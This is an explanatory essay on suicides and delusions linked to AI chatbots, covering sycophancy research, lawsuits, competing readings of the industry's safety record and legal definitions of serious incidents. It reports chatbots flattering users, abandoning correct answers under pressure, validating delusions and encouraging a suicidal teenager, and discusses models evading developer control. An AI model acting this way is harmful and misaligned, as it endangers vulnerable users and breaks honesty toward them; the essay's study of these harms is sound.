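# Suicides, delusions and the safety record of AI chatbots

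## Chatbots, vulnerable users and the claim of a good safety record

AI chatbots, which are computer programs that converse in ordinary language, have become an everyday tool for a large part of the world's population since the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People turn to them for help with homework, computer code, medical worries and loneliness. Some users have died by suicide or fallen into delusions during long exchanges with chatbots, and several families have sued the makers. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversation with characters on the Character.AI service, and his mother sued its maker. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. Both lawsuits alleged that the chatbot contributed to the death, meaning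 that it made the death more likely, whether or not it was the only cause.

Over the same years, other people, including some chatbot makers, have said that the public use of language models has a good safety record. Whether that claim is consistent with the deaths depends on exactly what it means, how chatbots work and who uses them.

### How a chatbot works and why it flatters

Every current chatbot is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It adds one piece to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. When the user answers, the software gives the model the conversation so far, along with standing instructions from the company, and the model produces the next reply. The model has no other information about the user, so a tone of voice, an empty flat or a third night without sleep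 affects the reply only if it shows up in the text.

Companies build such a model in stages, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on selected pairs of instructions and good responses, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. Then, in preference alignment, people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers adjust the model towards the kind of response people chose. The best-known method for this last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict which responses human raters will like, and then train the chatbot to score well with it.

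Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or of the user's interest. The usual explanation is that if raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, a model that learns from their ratings will learn to agree. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises the main evidence, which comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. Sharma's group analysed human ratings collected by the AI company Anthropic and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Both the raters and the reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

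A small bias of this kind can grow in training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a method in which developers maximise the reward while limiting how far the model may drift from its starting point. A single number sets how hard they push for reward. Suppose the reward model scores a flattering answer slightly higher than a candid one. In the standard mathematical form of the method, doubling that number squares the effect, so if training at one setting triples the odds of the flattering answer over the candid one, training at twice that setting multiplies the original odds by nine.

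Yang and colleagues doubt that training on human preferences is the main cause of sycophancy. They studied three families of small language models whose developers had published a copy from every stage of training. Three tests measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it sided with the user's stated opinions, and how far it protected the user's self-image when giving advice. In every comparison, the copy that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training scored at least 92% as high for sycophancy as the copy that had been through both. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the advice test, the jump came during supervised fine-tuning, when scores rose from about half or less to about three quarters or more.

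These were research models, and the companies behind the popular chatbots do not publish intermediate copies of theirs, so outsiders cannot repeat the exercise on ChatGPT. However, *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026), a review by doctors and AI researchers in London, cites a test of longer conversations in which preference training and related tuning did amplify sycophancy. It seems safest to treat human approval as one source of sycophancy among several. If much of it comes from material that developers select, correcting the ratings alone will not remove it, and "users like it" becomes a weaker explanation for it.

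### Long conversations and memory

Most tests of chatbots use short exchanges, but the conversations in the reported deaths and delusions ran for weeks or months. Length matters because each reply continues the text so far, including the chatbot's own earlier replies. If a user has spent an evening describing a secret discovery in physics and the chatbot has praised it twenty times, the next reply continues a text in which the discovery is real and important, and a sudden "this is mistaken" would be out of place. In the test of longer conversations that Au Yeung and colleagues cite, models under sustained pressure from a user typically gave up their original position within a few turns.

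Au Yeung and colleagues propose a mechanism called bidirectional belief amplification, in which the user's messages shape the chatbot's replies, and the replies shape what the user believes and writes next. A social media feed also adapts to its reader, but it does not write replies about the reader's own ideas.

Memory extends the loop beyond a single conversation. A language model does not by itself retain anything from one chat to the next, but many chatbot products now store notes about the user or search old conversations, and add what they find to the text the model receives. Users no longer have to explain their job or illness every time, but grief or suspicion they expressed in March can also affect a reply in June, even in a new chat. Products are moving towards more memory. Scribner (2026) reports in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* that OpenAI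 introduced Dots, an assistant that runs continuously, in September 2026. The company calls it an "extension of you" that can learn over time what matters to its user.

### General chatbots, companion chatbots and their users

A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is a conversational product for any task. A companion chatbot is built to act as a friend, partner or character. Replika offers each user an artificial friend, and on Character.AI people talk with invented or imitated personalities, many of them written by other users. The two kinds often run on similar models, but the makers of companion chatbots sell the relationship itself, including warmth, a personal history and reasons to come back.

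People form attachments to general chatbots as well as companion chatbots, so the line between the two is blurred in practice. Au Yeung and colleagues describe a study of 3,500 people in ten countries in which 68% rated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, as human-like. They based this on the flow of the conversation and the model's apparent grasp of their point of view, not on any theory about machine consciousness. In another experiment in the same review, people trusted a system more when it used a voice and referred to itself as "I". Setzer talked with a companion chatbot and Raine with a general one, so a safety record that covered only one kind would omit one of the two best-known cases.

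A very large and growing number of people use chatbots. CTV News reported that OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and announced at the end of July that it had passed one billion active users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. This is OpenAI's own count, and it excludes people who use only competitors' products.

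### Vulnerable users, delusions and psychosis

A vulnerable user is someone at raised risk of harm from a conversation, for example because of youth, isolation, mental illness or crisis. Vulnerability can depend on circumstances and be temporary. An adult with no psychiatric history who stops sleeping after a bereavement may be vulnerable for only a month. The chatbot company usually knows little about a user beyond their account details, perhaps a stated age, and what they type.

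The word "vulnerable" can also make the claim circular. If everyone who comes to harm is called vulnerable afterwards, then "chatbots harm only vulnerable users" can never be false, and we learn nothing from it. The label has to be based on facts that were true before the harm. Even then it does not settle who or what was responsible, because a badly designed product may hurt people at raised risk the most.

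The DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in the light of conflicting evidence. The World Health Organization's classification, the ICD-11, adds that the belief is not normal in the person's culture. Someone who picks up a false theory from a chatbot but drops it when a friend objects does not have a delusion. Psychosis is a broader term for a state in which a person loses contact with reality. Its symptoms include delusions, hallucinations (perceptions without an external cause) and severely disorganised speech or behaviour.

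Newspapers have called the new cases "AI psychosis", but no diagnostic manual recognises such a condition. Au Yeung and colleagues report that the cases so far consist mostly of delusions, typically about the chatbot's consciousness, its love for the user or some special knowledge, and that hallucinations are rare. "AI-associated delusions" is a more exact name. It refers to fixed false beliefs that begin or worsen during intensive chatbot use, and it leaves open whether the chatbot caused the belief, made an existing illness worse or merely gave the delusion a subject.

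In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (a state of abnormally raised mood and energy) in a given week, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. As Au Yeung and colleagues point out, those shares amount to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people, and nobody outside the company has checked them. The figures are based on what users wrote, so they don't show whether ChatGPT made any of those people better or worse, but they do show that many people in serious difficulty use it every week.

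### What a good record could mean

The good-record claim is that public use of language models has so far been free, or nearly free, of serious incidents. People who make it can mean quite different things.

The strongest version of the claim is that chatbots have seriously harmed nobody. One well-established case is enough to disprove it, so arguments over this version are about whether a particular event was serious enough to count against a safety record and whether the chatbot contributed to it. A defender can deny either point, and people disagree about what counts as "serious".

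A milder version of the claim accepts that harm has occurred but holds that there has been little of it for the amount of use. A single death can't settle this claim, because it depends on the rate of harm. Even a low rate can mean many people are harmed. With 1.2 billion weekly users, a harm that affected one user in a million would affect 1,200 people. The rate must also be compared with the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs regardless of the factor under study. People died by suicide and developed delusions long before chatbots existed, and among more than a billion users, some would have died by suicide in any given week whatever software they had been using.

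The rate of harm also depends on which users are counted, since a harm that is rare among all users may be common among isolated teenagers who talk to a companion chatbot for hours a day. The number of cases is uncertain too, and could be too high or too low. Dramatic cases are more likely to reach journalists, as Au Yeung and colleagues note, and good data on heavy users who come to no harm are lacking. But a death is not counted if no relative discovers its connection with a chatbot.

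The weakest version of the claim is only that there has been no catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale that AI safety laws and companies' safety frameworks address, usually dozens to thousands of deaths or vast damage. Deaths that happen one at a time don't contradict it unless they are added together, and people disagree about whether they should be. This version is the easiest to defend and the least informative about the families' court cases, because the absence of a catastrophe does not show that lesser harms are rare, and even if they are rare, some may have occurred.

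Each version of the claim is about the past. Concluding from it that more capable systems will be safe requires another premise, that later systems will go wrong in similar ways, no more often and with no worse results. Someone who accepts that there has been no catastrophe can still reject this premise, because a more capable system may be able to do things that today's chatbots cannot. Others may believe that chatbots have contributed to deaths but expect later systems to be safe because they think companies correct their products after each failure.

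People arguing over that step often borrow a term from the study of accidents. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, uses "normalization of deviance" to describe how an organisation comes to accept a known fault because it has not yet caused a disaster. Her example is NASA, where engineers knew for years that seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets were eroding. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the erosion was no threat, until Challenger was lost with its crew in 1986.

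## Five views of what the record shows

There are roughly five overlapping views of what the deaths and delusions show about the safety of chatbots. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, for example, has expressed pride in the company's record and has also called such cases tragic. One of the writers most worried about an AI catastrophe doubts that chatbots make suicidal people worse off on the whole.

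### The record is good

At the TED conference on 11 April 2025, its head, Chris Anderson, asked Altman how many people had left OpenAI's safety team, and why, according to a transcript by The Singju Post. Altman said that he did not know the exact number and that people held different views about AI safety. "I would really point to our track record," he went on. He said that something like a tenth of the world used OpenAI's systems a lot, and that "we are very proud of the safety track record".

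Altman did not say what the record contained, so his listeners had to guess which version of the good-record claim he meant. The big risks he had named a little earlier were new kinds of bioterrorism, cyberattacks, and models that improve themselves until people lose control of them. He put worries about disinformation, or about "models saying things that they don't like", in a separate group. Neither group included harm to a user through months of conversation. He also presented closeness between user and chatbot as a benefit. OpenAI had announced a stronger memory feature for ChatGPT the day before, and Altman said that over the years the product would become "this extension of yourself, this companion". He probably meant that there had been no catastrophe and few smaller harms relative to the amount of use, and he did not say that nobody had been harmed.

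Anderson objected that a track record "isn't the issue in a way", because AI was gaining power so quickly that people feared "we may wake up one day and the world is ending". He wanted a plausible assurance that OpenAI could shut things down fast if it saw danger. Altman agreed that this mattered and that the stakes would rise, but said developers learn to build safe systems by releasing them and improving them step by step, "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low".

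OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment. The company releases a series of gradually more capable systems instead of developing one in private until it is finished. Each release exposes faults that laboratory tests missed, developers correct them, and the public and lawmakers get used to the technology. *For All Issues So Triable* (2025), by the AI policy writer Dean Ball in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, quotes OpenAI's statement that society "must have time to update and adjust to increasingly capable AI". Without such releases, the first serious fault might appear in a far more powerful system that nobody outside the company had used. On this reasoning, a good record can include failures if they came early, did less damage than they would have done later, and led to corrections.

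The French computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, defended the release of AI models in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun* (2023). Meta had begun to give its models away, which a Stanford researcher had compared to making a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store. LeCun replied that open generative models had existed for several years and "we have not seen a massive use of those things" for disinformation, cyberattacks or the design of lethal pathogens. He expected some people to misuse AI, as some had misused the printing press, but thought the benefits to society would be overwhelming.

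LeCun's claim is narrower than Altman's. It covers only deliberate misuse of open models up to 2023, not harm to ordinary users. Sewell Setzer died the following February, so the statement has no bearing on companion chatbots. In the same interview, LeCun compared AI to aviation, where it took "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering" to make airliners very safe. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the process. Their note also applies to iterative deployment, because a company that finds a product's faults by letting the public use it will sometimes find them when someone gets hurt.

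Ball accepts this. Tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, also deals with harms after they have happened, not predicted ones, and he calls it a legal counterpart of OpenAI's own strategy. He concludes that a company that chooses to learn from real use also chooses "some number of tort lawsuits".

*Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a milder version of the claim that chatbots have a good record. It describes delusions as troubling and suicide as tragic, but adds that AI psychosis has affected "very few people as far as anyone knows", while millions of conversations with chatbots are helpful. The qualification "as far as anyone knows" is important because no public body had been counting the cases.

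### A billion users will include many people in crisis

Andy Masley's *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense* (2025) replied to a series of articles about people who had come to believe that a chatbot was God. Masley calls himself a critic of AI and wants other critics to choose better arguments. He wrote in June 2025 that about a billion people used chatbots every week. By his own very rough estimate, far more of them were already prone to religious delusions than had developed one about a chatbot. He argued that when one person in eight uses a product, "millions of its users will have bad mental health", and that some thousands will show signs of illness in the way they use it.

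Masley asks readers to imagine a report that thousands of YouTube users think God is speaking to them through the videos the site recommends. He would not be surprised, and would think it silly to ask YouTube what it was doing to prevent this. He is also unimpressed by the rise in reports during April and May 2025, because ChatGPT's weekly users doubled around then, and twice as many users should mean twice as many with delusions.

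He argues that the trouble began when these people took an interest in mysticism or conspiracy theories, often during an episode of mental illness, and that without ChatGPT they would probably have found similar material through Google, along with communities to encourage them. He adds that it takes a lot of effort to make ChatGPT endorse a mad idea, and that anyone who makes the effort and then trusts the answer has already lost touch with reality.

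Masley also objects on grounds of freedom, whatever the numbers turn out to be. He wants companies to treat him as an adult and let him ask a chatbot to play God if that amuses him. He thinks safeguards strict enough to protect every delusional person would spoil the product for everyone else. In his view, delusional people need therapy, medication and help avoiding products that might harm them.

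These arguments are strongest for delusions in adults, the cases Masley had in mind. He wrote more than two months before the Raines sued OpenAI, and his appeal to adulthood does not cover a boy of fourteen or sixteen. His claim about effort is also hard to reconcile with the test of longer conversations that Au Yeung and colleagues cite, in which models soon gave way to a persistent user.

Changes to the product are an alternative to his explanation for the surge in spring 2025. *AI Craziness Notes*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter on AI, summarises an analysis by Adele Lopez, who studied online groups that had formed around mystical chatbot personalities. Lopez found far less of this activity before OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March 2025, and a further increase after the memory feature arrived on 10 April. More users and a changed product would both have produced a rise at about the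 same time, so the timing alone is not enough to tell which was responsible.

In the corresponding argument about suicide, Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* describes an "almost desperate need to find something" to blame after such a death. Over the years, the blame has moved from cyberbullying to social media to Amazon, and now to generative AI. This is a reason to be cautious about blaming any single cause, but it does not show that chatbots had no part in the deaths.

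Altman himself appealed to the number of users in January 2026. TechRadar's *It is genuinely hard; we need to protect vulnerable users* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI and whose company makes the rival chatbot Grok, had shared an article that connected ChatGPT with nine deaths and warned people not to use it. Altman replied on 20 January that almost a billion people used ChatGPT and "some of them may be in very fragile mental states". He also called the cases "tragic and complicated situations that deserve to be treated with respect", Complex reported. He wrote that OpenAI had to protect vulnerable users while keeping its tools useful to everybody, and that Musk complained on some days that ChatGPT was too restrictive and on others that it was too relaxed.

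NDTV (2026) reported that Altman then turned to Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, and said that more than 50 people had apparently died in crashes related to it. The comparison weakens his defence, because he counted deaths against Tesla without asking how many people drove with Autopilot or how many would have crashed anyway. His remark about a billion users raises the same questions about ChatGPT.

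Altman pointed to the scale of use and the condition of some users. Readers could infer from this that the deaths were coincidences, but he never said so. His reply fits the milder claim that harm has been rare for the amount of use, but does not support the claim that chatbots have harmed nobody. It also fits the claim that stricter safeguards would have drawbacks for other users.

### People have died from a defective product

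Matthew Raine, Adam's father, answered Altman's TED remark five months later in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Raine, 2025). He wrote that Altman had made OpenAI's philosophy clear on "the very day Adam died", quoted Altman's words about feedback and low stakes, and asked the committee and Altman, "low stakes for who?"

The TED conversation took place on 11 April 2025, and Ball, following the parents' complaint, places Adam's last exchange with ChatGPT and his death on the morning of the same day. Altman said the stakes were "relatively" low, comparing today's chatbots with the more powerful systems he expected to follow. Raine was asking about the people who use today's chatbots, and the stakes for them can include a boy's life even if they are low by Altman's comparison.

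Raine holds that ChatGPT was at fault in his son Adam's death and that OpenAI could have prevented it. He said the chatbot began as a homework helper and became "a confidant, then a suicide coach". He told the senators that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to beat Google to market. He also said that the company flags messages like Adam's internally but does not alert parents or the authorities, and that the family "only found out by chance".

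That last complaint bears directly on iterative deployment, because a company can learn only from failures it knows about. Adam's parents discovered the conversations when they got into his phone about a week after he died. Raine asked OpenAI to either guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o at once.

Other plaintiffs also blame the design. Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, alleged that Character.AI's makers had programmed its chatbots to present themselves as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover", according to Reuters, as cited in The Quantum Record's *Emerging Risks of AI Chatbots Include Suicide and "AI Psychosis"*. Two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and delusions even when they had no earlier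 mental health problems, and that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

The first of those allegations, if true, is the most direct answer to the argument from chance. The Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, blames the harm in these cases on ChatGPT's "engagement-maximizing design tactics". The state of Kentucky also sued Character.AI's maker in early 2026 over what it called "psychologically manipulative interactions with minors" (quoted in Psychiatric Times, 2026).

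These are all accusations by one side. Ball thinks the facts the Raines allege look bad for OpenAI, but he notes that their complaint includes few references to the model trying to send Adam to a doctor or another person, and he is sure GPT-4o tried many times.

Psychiatrists have made a medical version of the case. Allen Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, and a student named Ramos wrote *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* for Psychiatric Times in 2025. "Iatrogenic" means caused by medical treatment. They argue that companies built chatbots to hold attention by validating whatever the user says, which makes them good company for people with everyday stress but dangerous for people who need to be contradicted, such as those with psychosis.

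In the United States, a new drug must go through preclinical research, randomised trials, expert review and monitoring after it goes on sale. The popular chatbots went through no comparable process, though many people use them as therapists. Frances and Ramos call these users "experimental subjects who have not signed informed consent". Like LeCun, they draw a comparison with aviation, but they use it to make the opposite case, arguing that nobody can build or repair a jet plane while flying it.

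Frances and Ramos admit that their evidence is anecdotal. They searched academic databases and the press for about nine months, and they list real cases alongside tests in which someone posed as a patient. A list like this can establish that chatbots sometimes produce dangerous replies, but not how often they do or how many users are harmed as a result. Frances and Ramos hold the companies partly responsible for this gap, because the companies do not carefully track or openly report adverse effects.

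Some people in the industry agree that the harm is real. Nicholas Carlini, the author of *Are large language models worth it?* (2025), is a researcher at Anthropic who would benefit financially if language models succeed. He writes that saying the models are not already harmful "is just wrong", and bases this on the Raine case. He accepts that ChatGPT responds safely in almost all conversations of this kind. But when a model fails in a small fraction of cases and talks to millions of vulnerable people, he writes, "someone dies". Altman also cites the very large number of users, some of them fragile, but he offers it as a reason for understanding, while Carlini sees it as a reason to expect that a rare fault will kill.

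### The harms are real but differ in kind from catastrophe

Another view is that the record, good or bad, is not evidence about catastrophe. Anderson's objection on the TED stage covers the good part of the record. If people fear a sudden jump in the power of AI, years of mostly harmless use of weaker systems offer little comfort. The same reasoning applies to the deaths. A chatbot that agrees with a despairing teenager harms one person at a time, through conversation, over weeks or months. In the usual catastrophe scenarios, a model gives a terrorist expert help with a pathogen, or a system acts by itself against the people who run it. A safeguard against one kind of harm may not work against another. Someone can hold this view and still think the deaths scandalous.

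Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for their scepticism about inflated claims for AI, come close to this position in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define misaligned AI as AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user. They set aside "everyday cases of misalignment, such as toxic outputs in a chatbot", and discuss only catastrophic misalignment of advanced AI. They call this a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. An asteroid that might hit the earth is a speculative risk in this sense because more measurements will show whether it is on course, whereas no measurement could remove the uncertainty about nuclear war.

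They do not fully hold the view, however. They use the distinction to say which risk they are analysing, and they doubt the catastrophe partly because they think everyday failures do carry information about worse ones. Organisations, they argue, give a system consequential work only after it has proved reliable in less critical settings. A system that took instructions over-literally or lacked common sense would fail there, leading to "immediate shutdown and redesign".

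On this account, a chatbot that encourages a suicidal boy has failed an early test, and its maker's response becomes important evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor also give a reason to doubt that such feedback always works. When a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. With social media, cause and effect are extremely hard to establish, and researchers still disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Harm from long private conversations looks more like the harm from social media.

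Ball gives a practical reason to consider the two kinds of harm separately. He wrote that researchers have better methods for measuring and reducing the risk that a model helps develop a bioweapon than for deciding how a chatbot should treat a mentally troubled teenager. If he is right, a company's failures with teenagers are a poor guide to how well it handles bioweapon risk.

But Ball then weakens his own distinction. The Raine case raises the questions of whether a well-behaved AI should do exactly what its user asks, when it should refuse, and who decides. Ball says these are the questions that most trouble policy researchers who think about where AI is heading.

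Carlini and Mowshowitz also treat both kinds of harm as real and related. Carlini compares the people who worry about each to two groups of protesters at a coal-fired power station, one living in its soot and the other fearing for the climate. He thinks they should be allies, since the reality of one danger doesn't reduce the other. Mowshowitz believes that work on one set of problems helps with the other, so he rejects the suggestion that attention to catastrophe comes at the expense of today's users. Both reject the idea that a company's conduct in one area is no evidence about the other.

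Anyone who does hold the view strictly can't cite Adam Raine's death as evidence that catastrophe is coming, or the good record as evidence that it isn't. LeCun told TIME that nobody yet had a good design for a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than people. If so, we can learn little about such a system from the behaviour of present models, and neither the lack of misuse he pointed to in 2023 nor the later deaths are much evidence about how dangerous it would be.

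### The harms are an early sign that developers lack control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI, if anyone builds it with present methods, would probably kill everyone. In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, a companion to their 2025 book, they explain why they think today's harms are evidence for this view. They are concerned that the models encouraged delusions while "seeming to know better", and kept doing so while the companies were trying to stop it. They don't claim that small harms now will grow into large ones later, and they grant that chatbots have done substantial good.

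They support the point about knowledge with the models' behaviour. When asked whether it is wrong to push someone towards psychosis, ChatGPT agrees that it is and explains how to avoid it. Yet in a long conversation that drifts towards grand discoveries, it praises the user and goes along. Their example, from the New York Times, is Allan Brooks, who became deluded in conversations with one chatbot and got free partly by showing its claims to a second, which identified them as baseless. When the journalists tested the second chatbot, it slid into the same behaviour.

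Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument from chance with an invented man called John. He agrees that inflaming psychosis is bad, and that telling a person on the edge of psychosis that they are a genius with secret knowledge will inflame it, but he tells his vulnerable friends exactly that. Yudkowsky and Soares say we would not want to give John great power, even if some of his friends would have become ill anyway or he was helpful to most people he met. Their argument therefore does not depend on how many deaths or delusions chatbots caused, although they believe that some of the affected people had been healthy.

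On the second point, they cite OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. By the company's own account, the update unintentionally made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI changed the model's instructions within days and promised better training, but the flattery continued into August, sometimes in a weaker form. They say developers "grow" AI models through training rather than build them part by part, so a model ends up with a rough stand-in for the goal its developers had in mind. They expect this mismatch to matter much more in a system powerful enough to act on it.

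Mowshowitz makes a similar argument about the mystical chatbot personalities that Lopez described. Nobody planned them, he writes, and they show "what happens when capabilities are still poor" and there is little or no intention behind the behaviour. He thinks OpenAI should be held accountable for what happened to Adam Raine. But he would be "very surprised" if conversations with chatbots made things worse overall for suicidal people, because in most of them the chatbot repeatedly urges the user to seek help, and many of these users had found nobody else to listen. These opinions are consistent because he uses the cases as evidence of how models come to behave badly, which doesn't depend on whether chatbots do more good than harm.

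The plaintiffs' explanation of the same behaviour is hard to reconcile with this one. Psychiatric Times quotes them as attributing it to "deliberate design choices". If OpenAI wanted a product that kept people talking, and built one, the deaths are evidence about commercial motives, and the company could have chosen otherwise. If it wanted an honest assistant but built one that flattered users, the deaths are evidence about the limits of its control.

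Both explanations may be partly true. Developers chose to train models on human approval, and they seem to have been surprised by how flattering the models became. Yudkowsky and Soares think companies will quite likely bring AI-associated delusions under control, but they already say that such a fix would only hide the underlying problem. Success in correcting chatbots would therefore do little to change their minds.

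### Where the views part

Altman and Raine apply different standards for what makes the stakes high, so more evidence about Adam Raine would not reconcile them. They would first have to agree on how serious an event must be to count against a safety record, and whether a single death is enough. Even if they agreed, someone would still have to count the events, and Frances and Ramos complain that the companies do not do this properly.

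What happened in the conversations is also disputed. Masley pictures a user who pressures a reluctant chatbot into saying something mad, while Raine describes a chatbot that drew his son away from his family. Full transcripts could show which picture fits a given case better, whereas a complaint contains passages the family's lawyers chose. It also matters how much of the plaintiffs' account a court has confirmed, particularly whether OpenAI knew of the danger and whether the product was legally defective.

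People disagree about whether a chatbot can cause delusions or only worsen them. Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, quoted in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, thinks serious cases are rare and more likely in people with existing mental health problems. But he says there is also evidence of trouble in people without any. They have typically been using a chatbot for hours on end, often with little human company and sometimes without sleep or food.

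Another question is how many cases would have occurred anyway. According to Raine's testimony, Altman estimated in a September 2025 interview that 1,500 people a week could be talking about suicide with ChatGPT before killing themselves. Someone who suspects coincidence can take this as an estimate of how many users would have died whatever software they used. Raine took it to show how high the stakes were and how many people the company had a chance to help.

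The case for iterative deployment depends on whether, and how quickly, companies correct the faults that public use reveals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to redesign a system after serious failures, before anyone trusts it with more responsibility. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to remove the visible symptoms without fixing the cause. The two pairs disagree partly about what companies have already done with chatbots, and partly about whether a remedy that works on a chatbot would also work on a much more capable system.

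## What counts as a serious incident, and who keeps count

Altman and Raine measured the stakes by different standards, and the people who write rules for AI also use different standards. Legislators in Europe and the United States, an international organisation and OpenAI have all defined in writing how bad an AI failure must be to count as serious. Under some of these definitions a single death is enough, while under others a hundred suicides in separate homes would not amount to one serious incident.

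### Where one death is enough

Article 3(49) of the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four kinds of harm. The first is "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health", so a single death is enough. The others are serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

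The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, released for comment in September 2025, gives "serious harm" to health a broad meaning. It can include a condition that requires a hospital stay, or a psychological illness that interferes with everyday life. The term could therefore cover a delusion that puts someone in hospital, as well as a death.

The draft also explains what "indirectly" means. An incident causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Lawyers call this a but-for test. In one of the Commission's examples, a system misreads a medical scan, and a doctor relies on it and makes a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. The incident still counts, even though the doctor's decision comes between the system's mistake and the injury. By the same logic, a suicidal person's own decision would not automatically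 put their death outside the definition.

The words "in its concrete form" also matter. If a man would probably have taken his own life some day, but would not have done so that week without a chatbot's encouragement, then on a natural reading the death that happened depended on the chatbot. This test therefore weakens the argument that fragile users would have come to harm anyway, unless "anyway" means at about the same time.

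Companies would still have grounds to object. The Commission treats a system as the cause of an incident only when people use it as intended or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and it excludes incidents that result from users' unexpected errors. A company could argue that a user who got a chatbot to stop giving warnings made such an error, and a family could reply that this was foreseeable because teenagers do it all the time. The Commission also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. If the plaintiffs are right that the makers designed their chatbots to keep people talking, a chatbot that did so was working as planned, and its maker might say that there was no deviation.

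The duty to report serious incidents under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act may never apply to ChatGPT. It covers only providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring or as safety components of regulated products. A chatbot for general conversation is not normally in that category. An amendment has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

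Article 55 of the Act applies to companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out the procedure for companies that sign it. A signatory must report a death within ten days of becoming aware of its model's involvement, and serious harm to someone's mental or physical health within fifteen days. The duty also applies when the company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model led to the death. Its first report covers the chain of events, and a later one must include an analysis of the root cause, with the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed.

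Signatories must also report relevant patterns, such as data on near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. For a chatbot, that could mean users who came close to suicide and survived.

Of the rules described here, this one comes closest to covering the deaths that families have sued over. But the European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models", so it may not cover the maker of a companion chatbot that runs on a smaller model. The reporting commitment also does not require the reports to be published.

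The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has drawn up non-binding definitions, which the Commission tries to stay close to. It defines an AI incident as an event in which "the development, use or malfunction" of a system directly or indirectly leads to harm, including injury to one person's health. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or to serious harm. Because the definition covers ordinary use as well as malfunction, a chatbot that worked exactly as its maker intended could still be involved in a serious incident.

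The paper *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* also lists the OECD term "AI disaster", for a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society. Because each scale has its own term, people can count a single death without calling it a disaster.

### Where it takes a catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident.

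The incident must also be one of three kinds: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. However many conversations end in suicide, they do not fit easily into any of these categories.

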